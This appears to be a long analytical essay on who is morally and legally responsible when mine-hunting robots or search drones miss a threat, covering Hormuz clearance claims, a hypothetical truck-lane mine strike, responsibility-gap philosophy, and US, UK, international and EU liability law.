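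After August, the claim that the strait was clear therefore depended less on the original search than on US forces having noticed every later attempt to lay mines. In Republic World's *Strait of Hormuz Cleared of Iranian Sea Mines, Commercial Ships Sail Freely*, Cooper described a squadron of sea drones on patrol in October. Patrols can miss a minelayer, and CENTCOM hasn't said how often it searches the lanes again.

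Iran has repeatedly claimed that ships are hitting mines. It reported one strike in July, said that a supertanker hit two mines on 31 August, and reported more strikes in October and November. Shafaq News' *US forces destroy Iranian mine-laying drone boat* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard said on 4 December that three tankers had caught fire after striking mines. JMIC said in late November that no official or national authority had confirmed any of Iran's mine-strike claims, and that Iran's recent statements had not named the ships.

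CENTCOM called the October claims false, but Gulf News' *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'* (2026) notes that CENTCOM did not say which incidents it meant or account for individual vessels. Physical damage can sometimes show whether a mine hit a ship. When the tanker *Al Salam II* caught fire on 25 August, maritime authorities reported a small hole just above the waterline and attributed it to an unknown projectile. JMIC counted 17 tankers struck between early November and the end of that month. If Iran publishes a picture of one on fire, outsiders will need details such as the size and position of the hole to tell a mine from a missile.

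### What remains secret

CENTCOM hasn't published how many mines it removed, how many passes the machines made, what share of test mines their sonar detected, or how much residual risk somebody accepted before the declaration. Iran demanded proof in October. CENTCOM has a good reason to refuse, because Iran could use detection rates by type of mine to choose which mines to lay next. But without this information, shipowners have to judge the search by the word of the force that carried it out.

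One possible compromise is to show the records to a few outside specialists whom insurers trust and publish only their verdict. Bill Hamblet, a retired US Navy captain quoted in the Financial Times report, says Washington needs to restore enough confidence for ships to sail more than it needs to prove that every mine has been removed. That describes the shipowners' decision well, but they could also become confident because ships had passed safely by luck.

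The public record establishes fairly little about delegation. US forces used machines for much of the search, sent divers to at least some of the suspected mines, and left the declaration to an admiral. The crews who then sailed through the lanes took most of the remaining risk, while a severe threat warning from JMIC was still in force.

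## Who is to blame when a machine misses a threat?

No authority has confirmed that a ship hit a mine in the Hormuz lanes after US forces declared them clear, so nobody has yet had to answer for a missed mine there. With an invented incident, we can change one fact at a time and ask who is answerable. In this incident, a robot searches a truck lane twice and reports it clear. The engineer officer opens the lane, and the fifth truck hits a mine that kills the driver. Investigators find that the robot's training data included no examples of this type of mine.

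The enemy who laid the mine also caused the death. In war, that may have been a permitted attack on a military target, but the enemy's role doesn't determine what the army and its suppliers owed the driver.

### Five versions of the incident

If the manufacturer found in its own tests that the sensor missed mines with very little metal, but left this out of the manual, it deserves most of the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which introduced the term, gives a good reason. A manual transfers control of a machine from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. We hold the person who lit a candle responsible if it burns down a house in ordinary use, but we hold the maker responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects that. Likewise, the officer who relied on the incomplete manual would not have expected the sensor to miss these mines.

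Conversely, Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that if the maker discloses a limitation, the people who use the machine anyway take over the responsibility. But that group may be large. If the army's buyers read the warning and never passed it on, the responsibility stays with them, not with the officer.

Suppose the manufacturer disclosed that it had never tested the sensor against such mines, and the procurement authority issued the robot without asking for tests. An officer in the field can't run a trial with hundreds of mines, and may reasonably assume that somebody already has. The authority is answerable because it let officers rely on that false assumption. The US Navy certified mine-hunting equipment whose effectiveness its test office couldn't judge. If that equipment missed a mine and a ship hit it, the same question of responsibility would arise.

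In another version, the tests were honest and the rules required a further check with radar, but the officer waived it. The officer's reason matters, because skipping the check may have been the safer choice if the convoy was under fire, but not if the officer just wanted to finish early. It also matters what the check could have found. If the rules had instead required a third pass with the same sensor, that pass would have missed this mine too, so waiving it would have been careless but would not have caused the death. If the radar finds about half of such mines, nobody can say whether the driver would have lived. Philosophers disagree about whether such luck should affect how much blame a person deserves. An army still has a practical reason to review waived checks even when nobody is hurt, since it will never hear of most of them if it investigates only after a truck explodes.

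Perhaps the robot detected the mine and referred it to the operator as an unidentified object, but the operator marked it harmless. Longo distinguishes three possible causes of such a failure: a lack of competence or an overload, a culpable breach of a rule, and a reasonable disagreement about the rule itself. An operator with four robots and a clear picture who approved the label without looking broke a rule. An operator with 11 cases waiting was overloaded, and whoever assigned that many robots is more to blame. Another operator may have studied the picture but disagreed with the unit's rule for calling out deminers, thinking it far too cautious. That operator should have raised the objection before the search and is probably still partly to blame.

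In the last version, everyone on the driver's side acted reasonably. The manufacturer disclosed every test, and the authority tried the robot against every type of mine it could obtain. The officer ordered all the required checks, and the estimated risk was within the limit. The operator had enough time and made no mistake. The enemy had only just built this type of mine, and nobody on the driver's side had seen one before. No one on that side seems to deserve blame. Matthias and Sparrow worry that autonomous machines will make such cases common.

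### Matthias's argument

The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control.
2. The makers or users of ordinary machines usually meet this condition, because they can predict what the machines will do.
3. Nobody can predict in detail what a learning machine will do, especially if it goes on learning while in use.
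4. So nobody meets the condition for some of the harm that learning machines cause.
5. Society will keep using these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. Therefore there will be more and more harm for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias illustrates this with a vehicle on Mars that learns from video which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and later drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle's decision was based on data it recorded on Mars. Matthias accepts that accidents without a culprit already happen. If a technician steers a vehicle from Earth, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. But Matthias expects such cases to become more common.

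Step 3 fits the lane robot only partly. If its software stopped learning before the army bought it, testers can measure how it behaves, and it should react to the same signal in the same way in the lane. But Matthias also points out that although people can test what a trained network does, they can't look inside it to see which information is missing. That applies fully to this robot, because nobody could have inspected its network and found that it had no correct label for the new mine.

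Step 1 is weaker than it looks because it leaves out knowledge of risk. In a footnote, Matthias argues that statistics don't help to decide who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, errors are still possible. But statistics help a great deal in the case of a search robot. The officer couldn't know that this mine was there, but did know that two clear passes left a risk of about 2.5%, and opened the lane on that basis. It is fair to hold people responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others, even when they can't predict which risk will lead to harm.

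Matthias has since shifted his emphasis, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple and rich people who can afford to ignore rules. That sounds more like the version with the dishonest manufacturer, where somebody is to blame but may escape it, than the version where nobody is to blame.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The machine makes no targeting error and has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. The argument runs as follows:

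1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't, because they neither control nor predict the choices of a truly autonomous machine.
3. The commander can't, because the commander's orders influence those choices but don't determine them.
4. The machine can't, because punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as a person's suffering does.
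5. So nobody can fairly answer for these deaths, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first step as a matter of respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The truck driver's family has at least as strong a claim on the army that sent the driver down the lane.

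The conclusion doesn't apply to the lane robot, for reasons that Sparrow accepts. Some deaths in war have no culprit, which is regrettable but doesn't condemn the means that caused them. The argument rules out only means of war for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, so a single new type of mine is no reason to stop using search robots. Sparrow also treats a merely unpredictable weapon like long-range artillery. The officer who fires accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place and remains responsible for them. The lane robot is much closer to artillery than to the imaginary aircraft, because it doesn't choose goals and only mislabelled or missed a signal.

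Sparrow's list of autonomous military systems includes a US Navy underwater vehicle meant to map minefields, but the argument is about machines that kill rather than incomplete maps. The closest case is a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar data and marks other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marking is wrong, and leaves the question open. The officer who receives the robot's report is in much the same position.

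### How a missed mine differs from a wrongful killing

An autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person causes the death directly. In the lane, a mine killed the driver, and the robot's report only influenced what people decided. The report contributed to the death if the officer would otherwise have taken the other road, but it made no difference if the officer would have sent the trucks anyway. An inquiry therefore has to ask what people would have done without the report, and their answers after a death may not be reliable.

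Blame in this case falls on whoever gave the false assurance, so the exact words matter. If the robot accurately reported that "two passes with a metal detector found nothing" and a staff officer shortened this to "clear" for the convoy, the staff officer gave the false assurance.

The victims are different too. Sparrow's first step is about what an army owes its enemies, but the driver was on the officer's own side and had orders to drive. The officer wanted the trucks to arrive, so drivers have some protection against carelessness. A farmer who ploughs the same ground ten years later has much less. By then the officer has left, the records may be gone, and the farmer has heard only that the army cleared the track.

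An assurance can also be withdrawn before anyone gets hurt, unlike a bomb that has already fallen. If the army learns of the new mine on Monday and the truck enters the lane on Thursday, whoever could have warned the convoy in those three days is responsible for failing to do so, even if the original search was faultless.

### Does starting the machine make the commander responsible?

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that people keep more control over machines than Matthias and Sparrow allow. The paper describes an automated car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots make a substitute that nobody planned. But they couldn't have started without the person, and they couldn't have refused to start. On this view, Sparrow's commander is open to blame because the commander could choose whether to activate the autonomous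 weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. Schieman also doubts that there is a responsibility gap, and takes it as obvious that people are in some sense responsible for what lethal robots do after people release them.

Under mission command, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, the leader sets the risk threshold, so an officer who says "the robot did it" can hardly claim that the risk came from the machine.

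But opening the lane put drivers in danger and starting the robot did not, so the argument works better when applied to the decision to open the lane. Even then, it shows only that the officer has to answer for that decision, not that it was wrong. If the other road was more dangerous, accepting a 2.5% risk may have been the best choice available. Calderonio concedes that blaming the person who pressed the button for everything the factory does "may be too much" when the result was unforeseeable, and claims only to narrow the gap. The argument also can't identify one responsible person, because the authority chose to issue the robot and the operator may have pressed the button on orders. And if the manufacturer hid a limit, the officer's choice was based on false information.

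### Can everyone in the chain share the responsibility?

Another answer is that it is a mistake to look for one culprit, because the manufacturer, the authority, the officer and the operator all contributed and each can be responsible for a part. This fits most real failures better than blaming a single party. Blame also doesn't have to add up to 100%, so if the manufacturer hid a limit and the officer waived the radar check for no good reason, neither is less to blame because of what the other did.

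In practice, a long chain of people also lets everyone blame somebody else. Longo describes designers who say they built only an early framework, data scientists who say they chose the best metrics, testers who say the system met its requirements, managers who say they relied on experts, and operators who say the machine acted on its own. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that this "problem of many hands" is older than AI, since companies and government offices have always produced it.

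Sharing blame works badly when all the faults are small. Suppose the manual was a little vague, the authority's test mines were a few years old, the officer trusted a slightly outdated estimate of the threat, and the operator was rather tired. Each party might deserve a mild reprimand, which seems far too little for a death, but it would be unfair to punish anyone more severely just because others made mistakes too. If everyone acted reasonably, sharing blame doesn't help, because nobody was at fault.

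### Taking responsibility in advance

A person can also accept responsibility beforehand without having done anything wrong. Matthias comes close to this idea when he writes that an operator who starts an ordinary machine according to its manual "signals her acceptance" of responsibility for what follows. Sparrow's first step also allows for this, because it requires that someone accept responsibility for a death or be capable of being held responsible for it.

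If the order names the officer who accepts the residual risk, the driver's family has someone to go to. The officer can tell them who decided and why, and make sure the army looks after them. Naming an officer may also fit how people already feel, since Longo reports that drone operators can experience "tragic remorse" even where nobody broke a procedure.

But accepting responsibility can't make a blameless officer guilty. Punishing an officer who did everything properly would be the injustice Sparrow fears, even if the officer had signed. The signature also doesn't cover dangers that others concealed. An officer who accepted a risk of 2.5% didn't accept the 10% that the manufacturer knew about. An officer's salary won't support a family for decades, so a promise to do so is worth little unless the army guarantees it. Superiors may also press a junior officer to sign in their place. Acceptance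 therefore means most when the person who signs has enough authority to refuse.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They reject Matthias's position, which they call "fatalism" because it presents the responsibility gap as new and impossible to close. They also reject "deflationism", the view that the gap is neither new nor a problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, for example, argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

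Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also count as deflationists, compare AI with bridges. A bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if engineers took all reasonable precautions, made failures as rare as is technically feasible, and kept the risk low for each person involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet established what reasonable care means for AI. The objection is fair, though somewhat weaker in humanitarian demining, where standards for all reasonable effort already exist. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves identify four responsibility gaps.

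#### Blame

This gap, where nobody deserves blame for the harm, arises in the incident only when everyone acted reasonably. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people with a ready excuse will take less care, that victims will be less likely to get compensation, and that angry relatives will look for a scapegoat. The first worry is serious if the excuse is always available, but much less so if people have to show each time what care they took.

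#### Moral explanation

One responsibility gap arises when people can't explain their reasons to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis. In the lane, another driver might ask the officer why they were sent down there. The officer doesn't need to understand neural networks to answer well, but "the robot said it was clear" isn't enough. A real explanation would be that two passes found nothing, the remaining risk was about one in 40, and the other road was under fire. This gap can open even when it is obvious who is to blame. To keep it small, the records should show the reasons people had at the time as well as the outcome, as Longo recommends.

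#### Public explanation

Officials have a duty to explain their conduct to a body that can question and judge them. After the incident, a parliamentary committee might ask why the army bought this robot and learn that the test results are classified or a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that AI moves discretion from the officials who deal with a case to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies. Choosing the score below which the robot ignores an object is a decision about the driver's safety, and a programmer may have made it without any official looking at it. A public inquiry isn't always possible during a war, but somebody outside the army and the company should be able to see the figures.

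#### Active prevention

The first three gaps concern what happens after harm. This one exists beforehand, when people aren't aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to carry it out. The manufacturer's engineers may assume the army keeps the list of mine types up to date, while the army assumes the engineers do. An operator may know that every unidentified object needs a careful look, but give in to an officer who has 12 trucks waiting. The gap would exist even if every truck happened to miss the mine. Armies should probably focus mostly on this gap, because closing it could have kept the driver alive, while the others matter only after the driver is dead or injured.

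### The operator as a "moral crumple zone"

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the people nearest to it can take the blame even though they had little control. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her fullest evidence comes from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and water drained away. The backup supply couldn't replace it because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. There was also no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from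 another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The president's commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the clogged filters and told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

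This is convincing evidence that the operators got too much of the public blame, though Elish says plainly that their actions made the accident worse. She chose this case and her other main one, the 2009 Air France crash that killed 228 people, to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often the pattern occurs.

In the lane, the operator who dismissed the unidentified object is the person most likely to be in this position. The log shows a name, a time and a click on "harmless". It probably doesn't show the meeting where somebody decided that one operator could handle six robots, so investigators who start from the log will find the operator first. A better inquiry would check what the operator was able to do. Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator with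 a blurred picture and 24 seconds lacked at least the information. But the idea shouldn't excuse every operator. If the picture was sharp and the operator didn't look at it, it is right to blame the operator.

The officer who accepted the risk could become a crumple zone as well, especially if the authority that bought the robot wrote the form.

### Does an unknown threat excuse?

Someone who never asked can honestly say that nobody knew about this type of mine. Whether that excuses anyone depends on who could have found out and how.

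| Who could have known of the type | What finding out would have taken | Does not knowing excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's own unit, which dug one up last month | Passing on a report | Not the person who failed to pass it on |
| A demining charity in the next district | Asking | Not the person whose job it was to ask |
| Anyone who tested the robot on captured mines | Money and some weeks | It depends on the price and on how many people would rely on the robot |
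| Nobody, because the enemy had just built it | Nothing would have worked | Yes, for failing to recognise this type |

Even in the last row, the excuse is limited. Nobody could have predicted this particular mine, but everyone involved knew the sensor might be unable to detect some types. An officer who allowed for such types in the estimate, as the 2.5% figure does, is not to blame, but a staff that assumed there were none can't use the new mine as an excuse, because that assumption was already unreasonable before the mine existed.

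The row about captured mines is the hardest, because the same ignorance can excuse one person and not another. The earlier calculation counted a truck strike as a loss of 100 units. Suppose a test costs 300 units and would show that the sensor can't detect 5% of the mines. The army could then use the different sensor for the second pass at no extra cost. In 1,000 lanes like the officer's, about 15 hold a mine of this kind, and the different sensor would find half of them. If a truck would otherwise have hit each mine it finds, the test saves about 750 units. If the authority thought the test had only a 50% chance of revealing such a weakness, the expected saving would be 375 units, still more than the test costs.

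For a single lane, the same knowledge saves less than one unit, so the officer had no good reason to pay for a test, but the authority that issued robots for 1,000 lanes did. If the authority decided not to buy a test, ignorance is a fair excuse for the officer but not for the authority.

Hindsight makes this judgement too easy. After the explosion, investigators know which mine mattered, but the authority may have had a list of 40 types and only enough money to test ten. Investigators should ask whether it chose the ten sensibly, not whether one more test would have saved the driver. A written record of the choice helps an authority that acted in good faith. It also helps expose a manager who cancelled a test for fear that a bad result would delay the contract. Cancelling a test for that reason is worse than never having thought of it.

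Not knowing about a type of mine also stops being an excuse for anyone who has received a report of it. If a second truck hits a mine of the same type a month later, nobody who received the report on the first can say that the type was unknown.

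## Who is liable in law?

The family of the driver killed in the truck lane may have a right to compensation even if nobody is to blame, but clear blame does not guarantee that they will get any. The result depends largely on who the defendant is, because criminal courts, international tribunals and civil courts apply different tests.

### The commander

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for crimes by subordinates that the superior failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, defines it for that court. To convict a military commander, prosecutors have to prove that:

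- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, such as a war crime
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly
- the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution.

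A case about the lane would fail on the first requirement, that a subordinate committed a crime. Overlooking a mine is not a war crime, and the robot can't be the subordinate because the court can try only people. An operator who carelessly clicked "harmless" would lack the intent that most crimes in the statute require.

It would be different if a sergeant knew that the lane was mined and forced villagers to walk along it ahead of the trucks. That would be a crime by a human subordinate, and the officer could be guilty of failing to stop it even if the officer had not ordered it. The robot's report might help prove what the officer knew.

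Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, warn against relying too much on the words "should have known" to hold a commander liable for trusting a flawed machine. In the *Blaškić* case, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard. They held that a superior must have information that gives notice of crimes, and that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. The argument is still open at the International Criminal Court, which has a different statute, and Article 28 of that statute is deliberately stricter on military commanders. But knowing of a 2.5% risk that a mine remains gives a commander notice of a possible accident rather than a crime.

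National military law is a more likely route to liability. In the US armed forces, for example, negligent dereliction of duty can be an offence, so an officer who skipped a required radar check to finish early could be charged even if no one committed a war crime.

### When a machine reports that a building is empty

A commander can face more serious legal trouble if a search report leads to an attack. For example, a commander might order artillery fire on a building after a drone flies through it and reports no civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its law of war manual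 also requires feasible precautions. Unlike command responsibility, these duties apply even if no subordinate has committed a crime.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Checking the basement is feasible for a commander whose drone has enough battery for another pass, while a commander with no drone may have to rely on binoculars. So better machines probably raise the standard their owners have to meet.

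The value of the drone's report also depends on the building. Suppose the drone detects civilians 80% of the time when they are present, and never reports any who aren't there. If the chance of civilians in a warehouse was 20% before the search, a report of "none seen" lowers it to about 5%. In an apartment block where the chance was 60%, the same report lowers it to only about 23%. The law sets no acceptable percentage, but a commander who treats both reports alike has hardly done everything feasible. The report's age matters too, because civilians can enter the building between the search and the attack.

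Armies may rely more on such reports in future. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In either arrangement, the people who plan or decide on the attack still have the duty to verify, and they can meet it only if they know what the machine didn't examine.

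A commander whose attack breaches Article 57 hasn't necessarily committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly but wrongly believed a building was empty will rarely be convicted. The commander's state can still be responsible for the breach.

### The state

States can't avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues point out that it makes no difference who or what carried out the act. Lawyers often use Article 8 instead, which concerns groups outside the state and sets a test that is much harder to meet. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice found that even financing and equipping a group and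 selecting its targets was not enough to attribute the group's conduct to the state. Applying that test to an army's own robot would make state responsibility harder to prove for no reason. Article 8 could matter if the army hired a company to operate the robot.

Attribution is only half of the case, because the state must also have broken an international obligation. Missing an enemy mine in a lane for its own trucks usually breaks none. The treaty duties mostly concern the mines a state laid and the ground it controls:

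- Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires parties to record their minefields on land, and to clear them without delay once active hostilities end.
- Protocol V to the same convention has similar duties for other explosives left behind by war, such as unexploded shells.
- The Ottawa Convention gives its members ten years, which they can ask to extend, to clear anti-personnel mines from land under their control.
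- At sea, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires its parties to do their utmost to remove the mines they laid once the war is over.

A mine that destroys a truck is probably an anti-vehicle mine. *An Ethical Mine Field?* (Sauer, 2024) notes that such mines remain lawful under the Ottawa Convention if they have no anti-handling device. The convention's ten-year clearance deadline therefore doesn't apply to them, although a farmer's tractor can set one off as easily as a truck.

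Allied navies swept the Corfu Channel for mines in 1944 and checked it in 1945, and people believed it was clear. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Albanian part of the channel, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949, in one of its first cases, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, although nobody had proved who laid the mines, because Albania must have known of them and had warned no one. The court later set compensation at £843,947, of which only £50,048 was for the dead and injured. It also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel again without Albania's consent.

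Albania was responsible because it knew about the mines and said nothing. How well the navies had swept didn't affect the judgment, because the court found that the mines were laid recently. The same principle could also make a state responsible if it finds a new minefield after others have declared the water clear and keeps the discovery secret.

#### Should a state pay when nobody was at fault?

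The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. Malik and colleagues discuss the proposal as a response to the problem that a machine can't form criminal intent. Victims could claim compensation from the state, which might test its machines more carefully if it had to pay for their failures.

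It fits a missed mine only loosely, because a search robot isn't a weapon and an enemy's mine caused the death. A government could extend the idea by promising compensation to anyone hurt on ground it had declared clear. The promise would help the farmer who ploughs the lane ten years later and can't prove what went wrong. But if the state pays for every accident on land it releases and for none on land it keeps closed, officials will have a reason to delay releasing land. A fair scheme would probably also have to cover people injured while waiting for clearance.

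### The soldier's own government

The driver's family will probably look first to the army that sent the driver down the lane. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* would be an obstacle. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but the court ruled that it does not cover injuries to service members that arise out of, or in the course of, activity "incident to service". One of the three claims in the case concerned a soldier who died in a barracks fire, allegedly because the army had housed him in a building with an unsafe heating plant.

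The rule clearly covers a driver on a military convoy, even if the army bought the robot without testing it and ignored warnings. The act also has separate exceptions for combat activities in wartime and for claims arising in foreign countries, so overturning *Feres* would not necessarily help the driver's family. The family would normally receive military death benefits without having to prove fault, but those benefits don't increase if the army's mistake was more serious.

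British law leaves more room for a claim. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the deaths of soldiers in Iraq, some in lightly armoured Land Rovers and one in a tank that another British tank fired on by mistake. The families argued that the ministry should have supplied better vehicles, training and equipment, including technology to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. By four votes to three, the court let the claims go to trial, without deciding whether the ministry had been negligent.

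The case depended partly on combat immunity, the rule that soldiers owe no duty of care to each other in battle. The majority interpreted the rule narrowly, so that it need not cover decisions about equipment and training that officials make far from the fighting. The majority also told trial judges not to impose unrealistic duties on the armed forces.

An officer who waived the radar check under fire in the lane would probably have combat immunity. The procurement official who issued an untested robot a year earlier might not, provided the claim was about careless testing and not about how much Parliament should spend on robots. An officer who waived the check in a quiet rear area falls between these two cases, and the outcome under *Smith* is uncertain.

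This division seems to place liability where the failure to find the mine could best have been prevented. But commanders and officials may become too cautious if they expect a court to examine their choices years later, a risk the dissenting judges took seriously. The American rule avoids that risk but also removes a good reason to test equipment before issuing it.

The ministry may also be liable for a defect that was the manufacturer's fault. Under the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, an injury caused by such a defect in equipment an employer provides also counts as the employer's negligence. The act binds the Crown and treats people in its service as employees, so the driver's family could try to rely on it even if the ministry had tested the robot carefully. A court would still have to accept that the hidden weakness was a defect and that it caused the death.

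### The maker

US law protects a maker that built what the government asked for. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued over an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
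2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A maker who left the robot's weakness with low-metal mines out of the manual would fail the third condition unless the army already knew about it. Disclosing the weakness could well protect the maker, because the army would then have chosen the design knowing about it. The defence therefore gives makers a reason to report bad test results, but less reason to run tests, since they only have to warn of dangers they know about.

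*Hencely v. Fluor*, decided on 22 April 2026, limits contractors' use of this protection. In 2016, an employee of Fluor, a contractor on a US base in Afghanistan, carried out a suicide bombing that wounded the soldier Winston Hencely. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law did not displace his claim, because the military had not authorised the conduct he complained of. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, the vote was 6–3 and the court rejected defences based on the Constitution, the combat exception and *Boyle*. FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield* explains that the court reads *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only if the government directed the very conduct that the lawsuit challenges.

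This matters most for a company that operates robots for the army. If its crew skipped the radar check against orders, the driver's family could probably sue the company. If the officer ordered the crew to skip it, the company could argue that the military made the decision.

The three dissenting judges would have kept such cases out of court. According to the law firm Freshfields, they were concerned that a trial could require secret material and the cross-examination of commanders about wartime decisions. This would be a real problem in a case about a missed mine, because the court would have to find out whether the officer would have opened the lane anyway. It was less of a problem in *Hencely*, which concerned how a company supervised its employee.

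Under *Feres* and *Hencely*, the family can't sue the army, which may have made the worst mistake, but may be able to sue a contractor. The contractor can't then recover from the government what it pays for a soldier's injury (*Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States*, 1977). Contractors will presumably raise their prices to cover that risk.

#### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers robots sold earlier. Under both, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The new directive makes clear that software is a product. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that under it courts must also consider a product's ability to go on learning after its sale.

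The directive's list of exclusions does not mention military equipment. A soldier or a soldier's family can therefore in principle claim for death or injury, though the damaged truck is not covered if the army used it only for professional purposes. The directive also lacks a general defence like the one in *Boyle*. A maker can rely on having followed legal requirements, but an army's order form does not count as one. Whether the directive applies to an accident in a war outside Europe depends on other rules about which country's law governs the claim.

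An important provision for search robots requires courts to take into account a product's failure to prevent damage, if that is its purpose. A maker therefore can't simply reply that the mine did the harm. But a robot isn't defective merely because it missed one mine. If its documents promised that it would find 90% of certain types of mine in certain soils, and it did, users were not entitled to expect 100%. A claim that the robot was defective is much stronger if the maker advertised that it would find "all mines".

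A court can order a maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. A maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. Claims against the maker also normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, so a farmer who hits a mine the machine missed in year twelve would be too late to claim.

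The table below applies these rules to four versions of the incident, assuming that the driver was a soldier and that the law in each heading applies.

| What went wrong | US government | UK Ministry of Defence | Maker, US law | Maker, new EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker hid a weakness | *Feres* bars the claim | May be liable even if it was not careless, under the 1969 act | *Boyle* defence fails if the army didn't know | Probably liable |
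| The army issued a robot it had not tested | *Feres* bars the claim | The claim may go to trial | Protected if it met the three conditions | Liable if the robot was defective; the army's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the family |
| An officer waived a check under fire | *Feres* bars the claim | Probably combat immunity | No claim without a defect | No claim without a defect |
| The enemy had just invented the mine | *Feres* bars the claim | No negligence | Probably no defect | Probably no defect, and the scientific-knowledge defence may apply |

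### After the land goes back to its users

When deminers finish a field, the parties sign a handover certificate that describes the area, the work done and the depth cleared. The certificate transfers responsibility for the land but does not guarantee that it is free of mines. A villager's signature may show that somebody explained the remaining risk, but national law determines whether it could also waive the right to compensation.

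The International Mine Action Standards are not law by themselves, and they leave each country to decide who is liable. The usual advice is that the state should take over liability once the operator has met the agreed standard of all reasonable effort, but that an operator who broke the agreed procedures should remain liable. This is sensible, because demining charities could hardly work if one missed mine might bankrupt them decades later, and a state is more likely than an operator to still exist when the accident happens.

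A search robot makes it easier to tell whether the operator complied. If the robot's track shows that it cut across a bend and missed the ground where the mine lay, the operator certified ground it had not searched. If the track is complete and the sensor was approved, the accident is part of the residual risk that the state accepted. But in a country without a liability law, the injured farmer may have to sue under ordinary negligence rules, and the certificate may be the only evidence left.

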